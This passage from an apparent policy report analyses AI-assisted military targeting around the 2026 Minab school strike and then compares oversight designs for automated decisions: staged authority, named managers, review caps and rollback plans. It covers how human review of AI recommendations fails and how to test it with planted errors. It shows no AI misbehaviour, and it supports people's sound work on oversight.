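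*Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report of 11 March in the Philadelphia Inquirer, explains who maintains the records. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the main database, where each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. A three-star commander usually gives approval, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive.

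### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A decision-support system recommends or ranks targets, and a person formally decides. The legal difference is clear, but it means little in practice if the person approves whatever the system recommends.

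Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza raised this concern before the Iran war. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names, including about 3,700 wrong ones, in about 206 hours.

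The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and settling the dispute would require the army's approval records.

### Maven in the Iran war

The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance, sensor and intelligence data on one dashboard. According to the Post's sources, it suggested targets during planning for the war, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the sites by importance. Its American version uses Claude, Anthropic's language model.

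Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

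CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 in the first days. Israel separately reported more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. These figures do not show how many targets software found first, because American analysts had spent decades compiling target lists for a possible war with Iran. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the school building had not already been on one.

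Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools had cut tasks from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Post's sources said the tools also evaluate strikes afterwards. A system that relied on an old label to suggest a target could therefore rely on it again to assess the damage, and report a successful hit on a naval base.

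### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, and the school got its own entrances. The school also had a painted sports field, brightly coloured walls and an online presence going back years.

The missiles struck during morning lessons. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN mission later counted 157 deaths. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile, and the second hit that room. But a father who was waiting at the door told the Post that two more blasts followed the first within five or ten seconds. Someone may have been able to cancel the later missiles if minutes passed after the first, but nobody could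 have reconsidered within seconds.

The first explanations appeared on 11 March. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US at fault, probably because of outdated data. One of the Post's sources said that the target list identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but could not say whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

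By late June, the Los Angeles Times had found that an analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder. The analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and the automated system meant to replace it is years behind schedule.

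On 7 July CNN reported a more serious failure. Its sources said that the databases had flagged intelligence on many Iranian sites as badly out of date, and that senior commanders had approved the strikes anyway for "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts appeared inside the platform on which staff developed targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the CNN report for China's state news agency, adds that Pentagon leaders were pressing officers for targets. Analysts first updated intelligence on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats, and intelligence on many lower-priority sites was still out of date when the war began.

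The Pentagon had also cut the staff of its civilian-protection programme, which it set up in 2022 and began to dismantle in 2025. Such staff advise commanders on where civilians live, work and study, so they might have recognised the school. No published finding links the cuts to the strike.

### The missing contribution

Nobody in the chain who was in a position to act had an up-to-date check of the facts. The analyst had supplied one in a 2019 note, but it never reached the people who chose the target. The other roles could then work as intended and still pass the error along.

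| Role | What it could have contributed | What reports say, or what probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Notice that the site had changed | Did so, in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Agency responsible for the entry | Correct the database | Left the old label in place |
| Vetting staff | Compare the entry with recent images | Unclear whether anyone ordered full vetting |
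| Harm estimators | Warn that children would be inside | Probably assumed a military building |
| Military lawyer | Question whether the target was lawful | Would have seen the same old label |
| Senior commanders | Hold back targets with old intelligence | Bypassed the warnings, according to CNN's sources |

Reports conflict most about vetting. American doctrine makes it optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers normally check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have requested a detailed software comparison of old and new images. Without that comparison, they had little reason to doubt the label.

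On this account, reviewers looked and missed the change, while on CNN's account, commanders knew the intelligence was old and went ahead. Both could be true of different people, but they imply different remedies. Better image comparison would help a reviewer who misses a fence, but not if a commander can dismiss the resulting warning without giving a reason or signing for it.

### Whether AI was to blame

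Albergotti reported on 18 March that people were to blame because human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. He cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Reports in September described a larger role for software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other press reports that month said investigators had cited overreliance on AI. On 23 October, with the Pentagon's inquiry still unpublished, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

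The March and September accounts can both be true. People could have let the entry go out of date, and Maven could then have recommended the site because the entry listed it as military. Just Security warned of this possibility before the September reports. Software that takes in an old classification can give an existing error "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer might treat the recommendation as independent confirmation of the entry it was based on.

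Investigators could test this explanation with records of what each approver saw. The records would need to show whether Maven's screen displayed the date of the intelligence, whether the warning appeared beside the recommendation, and what the approver had to do to dismiss it. If the screen left out the date, much of the fault lies with those who designed and accepted the system. If it showed a warning and an officer dismissed it, that officer bears more of the responsibility.

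### The damage review and the investigation

The military normally assesses an important strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. In the third, analysts, usually at the DIA, examine all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. Cohen reported for CNN on 16 July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July.

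A US official told CNN a separate investigation replaced it. Michigan Public (2026) had reported in March that this investigation would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The official said the Pentagon wanted a body independent of CENTCOM and of any agency with a role in the strike. The concern is reasonable because the DIA ran the database that contained the error and would have been reviewing its own work.

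Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have run at the same time, and that omitting the third stage after such a prominent strike was unprecedented. They suspected a political motive. In 2025 the DIA had contradicted President Trump by finding that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear capabilities, and its director later lost his job. A DIA review of Minab would have produced evidence that others could use, though it would not have assigned blame.

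The separate investigation was also less independent than it sounded. A general from outside CENTCOM led it, but lawmakers say he submitted a first version of the report to CENTCOM in April and that the command has held it since. The US official said the delay allowed further examination of failures going back years. Meanwhile, according to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM had limited access to the interviews to a handful of officers, even though other commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

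More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 2 July. Trump had first suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile. Asked in July whether he would release the report on the strike, he said he would have to speak to the generals and doubted that it could be conclusive. The families in Minab have no role in this process and cannot require an answer.

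### Verification, precautions and the state

International law permits attacks only on military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If in doubt about a school, they must presume it is civilian. A building's status depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so a label that was correct in 2012 is not enough. The US has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security notes that lawyers widely regard these provisions as customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

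Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available, and armies cannot recheck everything during a battle. Just Security finds it hard to excuse the Minab strike on these grounds, because the building could not move and commercial satellite images showed its new use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly concluded on 12 March that the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

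The US interprets the duty more leniently, requiring only a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. Someone must still defend that belief as reasonable, which became harder after CNN reported that the databases had included instructions for commanders to update the information before using it.

A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces whether an analyst, a commander or a program made the mistake. A claim against the US therefore doesn't require identifying the guilty officer, but it does require a forum that can hear it. The US no longer accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and in 2018 it announced that it was ending the treaty Iran had used to sue it there.

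States sometimes pay compensation without a court judgment. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mislocated the intended target, reportedly using an outdated map. The US paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building. Within a year, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. This failure involved no AI, and it had more visible consequences than Minab has had so far.

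### What a commander must have known

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilian objects. According to Just Security, a prosecution for that crime would probably fail if everyone in the chain believed the school was a naval building, even if the belief was negligent. The US is not a party to the Statute, though many of its allies are.

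*Command responsibility* makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security describes the test as whether the commander knew about the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under the Rome Statute, the conscious disregard standard applies to civilian superiors, while military commanders can be liable if they merely should have known. But a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If no subordinate intended to attack a school, there is no such crime, so the commander is not liable under this doctrine even if careless.

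The bypassed warnings only partly change this. Someone can know that a file is old without knowing that it omits a school. The warnings could support a charge of recklessness, which some courts, including the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, have accepted as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians. The question remains open, and EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

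Just Security's analysis treats dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. The person need not have meant to hit a civilian building. When the analysis was published, the failure seemed spread across a system, which made it hard to charge anyone. But if CNN's sources are right, particular commanders decided to ignore a particular warning. The offence covers only uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst at the DIA or an engineer at Palantir could not be charged with it.

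### The case for speed and the case for limits

Faster targeting has a clear military purpose, because a missile launcher may move or fire within minutes. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that the system's speed had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Better-informed targeting could also protect civilians. Some experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. Their argument should be taken seriously, because people had about ten years to correct the entry for Minab and did not.

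The case for using AI is stronger for verifying targets than for finding more of them. Suppose better data halves the share of wrong targets, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while automation raises the number of targets from 1,000 to 5,500. Wrong strikes would rise from 20 to 55. Albergotti, who thinks automated weapons may prove safer overall, accepts that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale. He worries more immediately that reviewers will approve targets without enough time to vet them.

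The need for speed also varies by target. Analysts in the Iran campaign had good reason to update their information on mobile launchers first, but that did not justify striking a fixed building before anyone had rechecked it. A commander might want to hit everything on the first day to keep the enemy from dispersing. That may justify striking a naval base early, but it hardly explains why nobody looked at a current photograph during weeks of planning.

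Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Software can relieve that shortage, but the remaining staff still need the skill to challenge the software.

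CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Like any second check, AI verification will help only if it uses different evidence from the first check, such as recent images and public maps.

### Directive 3000.09, Anthropic and Congress

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive governs weapons, so it does little to control software that recommends a target to a person who then orders a conventional missile strike.

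Anthropic, as Claude's vendor, barred its use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The administration called the company's objections a "supply chain risk" and began replacing Claude in its networks. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and its lawyers cited reports that the Pentagon had used Claude to help attack Iran within hours of acting against the company.

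The administration can fairly argue that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Anthropic can reply that no company has to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have ruled out what Maven reportedly did in Minab, because a person still made the final decision.

Congress has asked questions but received few answers. In March more than 120 Democratic members wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking about the use of AI in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a war crime. By mid-July, about two dozen Democratic senators had demanded an unclassified account of what went wrong. The Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, so they could not issue subpoenas on their own.

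### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. The US proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to WNYC's *Killer robots* (2026).

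Løvold (2026) describes how the draft text was weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is specific. Most countries initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Under the draft at about two o'clock on the last night, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

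The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028 that may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year. Campaigners regard it as another two years of delay.

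Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects to letting an algorithm determine who lives or dies, and says better technology cannot fix this problem. She also points out that the commander remains accountable for the use of force under existing law. The duty to verify a target was already clear before Minab, which gives some support to governments that consider existing law sufficient. But those governments still need to explain who can enforce the duty when the command under investigation holds the report. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not settle that question either, since Maven only recommends targets and would probably fall outside it.

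## Setting conditions for the next step and for going back

An institution that can test its reviewers, appeals and records still has to decide which results would justify automating another role and which would require returning a role to people. Governments and regulators have tried several ways to set these conditions. Each restores only some of the six contributions that people make to a decision, such as verifying facts or bearing consequences.

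### Staged authority in Utah

Under *staged authority*, software gradually gains freedom to act, and each step depends on the results of the one before. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain licensing rules for a company for a year while the state monitors the results. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot in which software issues first prescriptions for acne.

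A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The software then prescribes by itself until the 500th patient, and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sample as weekly, while ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as promising to review a tenth of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

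The agreement threshold is fairly easy to meet. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations before the pilot. A system with a true agreement rate of 92 per cent would still have about an 18 per cent chance of matching the physician's decision for at least 95 of 100 patients. A physician and the software can also agree on a wrong answer.

Also, software that sometimes makes serious errors can still have a record with none. If it makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ n, so statisticians use 3 ÷ n as the highest error rate compatible with a clean record.

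| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors in 50,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

These figures assume that the physicians notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the plausible error rates double, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent even after 500 cases in which they noticed no serious error.

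The pilot is therefore poor at detecting rare, grave errors. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without seriously harming any of them. The final stage might not reveal the problem either. If the software wrote 2,000 prescriptions a month and two were seriously wrong, a 10 per cent sample would have only a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but a patient whose skin cancer the app had mistaken for acne might report nothing for months.

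The pilot's narrow scope is mostly what protects Nolla's patients. The software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not cover severe acne. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a similar approach for software that writes code. Under this approach, the software gains authority over one class of action at a time, evidence from one class does not count towards another, and some actions always need a person's approval. On that principle, a good record with acne creams would not justify letting the software prescribe pills. An armed force could hardly use this staged approach to show that fewer than one strike in 10,000 hits a school, because it would first need about 30,000 correct strikes.

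### Who decides that a stage is complete

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic uses software to renew existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs and that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law professor Michelle Mello considers these safeguards meaningful. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urges caution about a step that may look modest.

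In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That was a reasonable answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about what the software would later do without prior approval. The board is only advisory, so it can question the office but cannot stop the next stage. The office says it has no interest in any company's success, but it runs the programme it is judging.

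It also depends on the companies for evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports of how often physicians agreed with the software's approvals and refusals, along with observations from the company's physicians. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, but the draft excuses its software from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. About three months after launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. It also said outside testers had found weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit.

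On 24 November the same office published a draft law with a stricter standard than its pilots use. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician would have to evaluate each output before it reached the patient. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count as meaningful review. By that definition, the second and third stages of both pilots involve no meaningful review, and such systems could operate only under a special agreement with the state. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office is still asking for comments.

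### A named senior manager

Britain's Senior Managers Regime holds individual managers accountable for specific parts of a financial firm. Parliament created it after the 2008 crisis, when senior bankers had escaped consequences by saying they did not know what was happening below them. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

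The regulators say the regime already covers AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it will rely on existing rules and does not plan extra ones for AI. It has not created a separate senior role for AI, so responsibility usually falls to the managers in charge of operations, risk or the business that uses the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called this a wait-and-see approach. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on an AI system.

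An ordinary IT failure provides the best evidence of how the regime might work. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. A company in the same banking group had built and run the platform. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's error rate without testing it would be in a similar position.

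This design brings back a person who can testify and bear consequences, but it does not bring back anyone to read the files. Cases against individuals are also rare and slow. Abarca's fine came five years after the failure.

A named manager can also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that someone else controls. The regime's test of reasonable steps offers some protection, as does Jarmak's rule that an organisation should assign responsibility only where control exists. Before accepting the role, a manager could ask for the power to suspend the system without permission, a budget for testing it, and a written record of any warning that the board overrules, since an institution that refuses all three probably wants someone to blame.

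### Human involvement graded by impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more human involvement when more is at stake. Since April 2020, most federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire about each system before using it and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, from Level I, where effects are brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are irreversible. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Higher levels also require more expert review and more senior approval.

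The directive reserves staff time for serious decisions, but departments score their own systems. A department that regarded income averaging as routine debt recovery might have placed Robodebt at a low level. At the upper levels, the person who makes the final decision can still rubber-stamp the system's recommendation.

Software at Canada's immigration department can approve part of a straightforward visitor visa application, but only an officer can refuse one. Most applicants get a faster answer, and a person still considers the applications of those who stand to lose most. An insurer could similarly let software pay claims but not refuse them.

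The EU's AI Act requires oversight of every system it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend its use if it poses a serious risk. Article 27 requires public bodies, lenders that score individuals and some others to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must include what they will do if the risks materialise, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a plan for going back.

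These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes pricing of life and health insurance but does not expressly include private insurers' decisions on claims. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, and the Act exempts military systems altogether.

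Nobody can yet know how well mandated oversight will work, though Green's survey of similar policies gives reason for doubt. The Act would be more effective if regulators asked for seeded-error test results as proof that oversight works.

### Limits on volume and ownership of batches

For decades, American law has limited how many cervical cancer screening slides a technician may examine in a day. The rules came after journalists found in the 1980s that overworked technicians at some laboratories were missing signs of the disease. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows about five minutes for each. The laboratory must also have someone re-examine at least a tenth of the slides that seemed normal. When imaging software began to direct technicians to the suspicious parts of a slide, regulators let a slide count as half if the technician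 looked only at those parts, so a technician could examine up to 200 slides a day under the same rule.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that better tools can raise the volume at which review breaks down but cannot remove the limit. An institution should therefore measure its review capacity again after each change and allow no more decisions than it can review. Under Utah's draft law, according to Nonalgorithmic, a review would not count if the clinician had too many outputs, too little time or too little information. The summary doesn't give a maximum number of outputs, so hospitals and courts might have to determine one.

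A cap protects verification and individual judgment, but it creates a queue. An office that can properly review 2,600 cases a day and receives 12,000 would fall behind by 9,400 a day. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or where mistakes have serious consequences, so the office could apply the cap only to those cases and let software handle small, reversible ones.

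Someone can then take responsibility for the small decisions in batches. Under European medicines law, for example, an expert called the *qualified person* must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer releases it. The expert relies on production records and test results rather than inspecting every tablet, and can refuse to certify the batch. Similarly, an insurance manager could hold back decisions on 5,000 small claims until examiners had read a random 300. If they found no serious errors, the manager could reasonably say that no more than about 1 per cent of the decisions, or 50, had serious errors.

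This is more honest than signing 5,000 unread files. But insurance claims vary much more than tablets do. If the software mishandled ten claims, all from people with one rare disease, a sample of 300 would have a better than even chance of missing all ten. The manager also cannot tell a claimant why a particular claim failed. Batch ownership works best when the claims are similar, and it still requires someone else to explain decisions and hear appeals.

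### Strict liability with insurance

An institution could also accept automatic decisions and pay for every wrong one, whether or not anyone was careless. British law has a similar rule for self-driving vehicles. If one causes an accident, its insurer normally pays the victim first and can then claim from the manufacturer, so the victim does not have to work out which company was at fault.

Utah's draft would make defendants easier to identify, though it stops short of strict liability. Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician's review could face a malpractice claim as if they were a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The pilots already preserve some liability. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office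 of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. Applicants must also submit their insurance policy before an agreement, according to the department's *Regulatory Relief Process* page.

Insurance ensures that money is available, and insurers can reward safer systems with lower premiums once they have enough data on losses. Until then, they may not want to offer coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

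Liability restores consequences for the institution, but it helps only people who discover that a decision was wrong. An applicant who receives a plausible refusal letter may never make a claim. A company can also treat compensation as a running cost, particularly if few people claim it. It would be harder to do so if the company had to pay everyone a random audit found it had wronged, whether or not they had complained.

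### Protecting staff who object

Staff are more likely to report a fault if they will not lose their jobs for doing so. British banks must appoint a senior director to protect whistleblowers. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint. Utah's draft would bar hospitals from requiring staff to use an AI tool as a condition of employment, so a nurse could decline to use one that seemed unsafe.

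The law can also discourage people from disagreeing with software. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3 per cent when no AI was involved and 72.9 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed. A doctor who knows this has a reason to follow a flag even when it looks wrong.

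The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8 per cent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75 per cent sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. An institution can therefore protect its reviewers by recording the system's false alarm rate and letting them judge each case before seeing the AI's result. These cases were hypothetical, so real juries may react differently.

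Utah's draft would also presume that a clinician met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, which should make it harder to shift blame onto the clinician. But none of these protections makes refusal possible again once the institution has removed the people who might refuse.

### Planning to go back

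Doctronic's draft agreement lets either side end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Going back would be fairly easy because patients could ask their own doctors for a renewal, as they did before. An insurer that has dismissed its claims examiners has no such alternative, even if its contracts allow it to go back.

In February 2024, a cyberattack forced Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that passed claims between American hospitals and insurers, to shut down its systems. Some services took weeks or months to return, and 94 per cent of hospitals in an American Hospital Association survey reported financial damage. AI did not cause the failure, but an institution that depends on one model could face a similar problem if it suddenly had to suspend that model because of a fault.

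An institution can estimate how many staff it would need to go back to human decisions. Suppose a travel insurer's software handles 2,000 small claims a day. If an examiner has 390 minutes a day and needs eight minutes for each claim, going back fully would take about 41 examiners. If the insurer has kept 12, they can decide 585 claims a day. The backlog would grow by 1,415 claims a day, to about 42,000 after 30 working days.

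Keeping 41 people in reserve might cost more than the automation saves. The insurer could instead decide in advance that, while the software is off, it will pay the smallest claims without examining them. If half the claims are for less than $100 and average $60, this would cost $60,000 a day and leave 1,000 claims for the examiners. The backlog would still grow by 415 a day, but the insurer would bear most of the cost of its own failure. It would need to watch for fraud and keep the arrangement short.

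The reserve staff also need practice to keep their skills. Once a quarter, the insurer could switch the software off for a day without warning and measure how many claims the examiners decide and how many they get right. A drill may also reveal that the examiners still depend on the software, for example to open customers' documents. Jarmak advises designing coding systems so that a failure cannot also disable the means of recovering from it.

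The insurer also needs contracts that require vendors to provide its data in a usable format, give it access to old model versions, and keep the service running for a period while it leaves. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support critical functions.

Before managers approve the next stage, they should decide which results would make them go back to the previous one. Once the savings are in the budget and the staff have left, every bad result will look temporary.

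### One gate for an insurer

Suppose the same travel insurer is at an earlier stage, where software recommends a decision on each small claim and an examiner makes the decision. The insurer wants the software to decide claims under $500 on its own, with examiners reviewing its refusals afterwards. It sets three conditions and tests them over three months.

| Measure | Needed to move forward | Result | Sends the insurer back later |
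|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that examiners catch | At least 80% at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval | 255 of 300, or 85% (81 to 89%): pass | Below 70% in any quarter |
| Appeals that a person decides within 10 working days | 90% | 93%: pass | Below 75% in any month |
| Decisions that an outsider can reconstruct from the records | All 60 files in a random sample | 54 of 60: fail | Fewer than 50 of 60 |

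The lower end of the interval matters because the percentage from a single sample can be high by luck. If the examiners had caught 246 errors, or 82 per cent, they would have failed because the interval would have started at about 78 per cent. The third condition is less strict than it looks, since even 60 successes out of 60 would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

The outsider could not reconstruct six decisions because the vendor had replaced the model and kept no copy of the old version. The insurer therefore stays at its present stage, however good the other two results are. A fast appeal helps a claimant less if nobody can establish how the insurer reached the decision.

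After renegotiating its contract, the insurer can try again with 60 new files. It should record every attempt, because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A process that loses 5 per cent of its records has about a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, but about a 21 per cent chance of passing at least one of five.

The thresholds for going back are lower than those for moving forward, so that small fluctuations do not switch the process back and forth every month. Some faults should lead to the software being suspended immediately, whatever the quarterly figures are. One example is a rule that misstates everyone's entitlement, as Robodebt's averaging did.

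These numbers are illustrative. An insurer should set its own after measuring how its human chain performed, because requiring 80 per cent would be odd if examiners working without software had caught only 60 per cent. The chief risk officer, not the claims director, should decide whether the insurer has passed. The insurer should withhold the software's permission to settle claims until the risk officer grants it, because, as Jarmak notes, an advisory review can record a rejection while the system remains free to act.

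### What waiting costs

Delay can harm people too. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and patients who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking their medicine. Suppose the travel insurer's examiners wrongly refuse 5 per cent of claims and the software would wrongly refuse 3 per cent. At 40,000 claims a month, each month of delay would cause 800 extra wrong refusals.

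That is a good reason to run the tests quickly and to drop conditions that protect no one. It is a weaker reason to skip the tests, because the insurer can know that the software makes fewer mistakes than its staff only if it has measured the error rates of both. Letting the software approve claims but not refuse them would bring much of the benefit sooner.

Competition is harder to deal with, because a careful insurer pays for reserve staff, drills and audits, while a rival without them can charge less. Customers can seldom see the difference until something goes wrong. A regulator can reduce the disadvantage by imposing the same conditions on everyone, but governments also worry about falling behind other countries, and the EU postponed its main oversight duties by 16 months. An institution that has to act alone could start with the cheapest measures, such as recording triggers in advance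 and planting errors in a queue, which cost little compared with keeping a full reserve of examiners.

### The designs compared

The evidence for most of these designs comes from other fields or from a few cases. No single design restores all six contributions, so an institution will usually need several.

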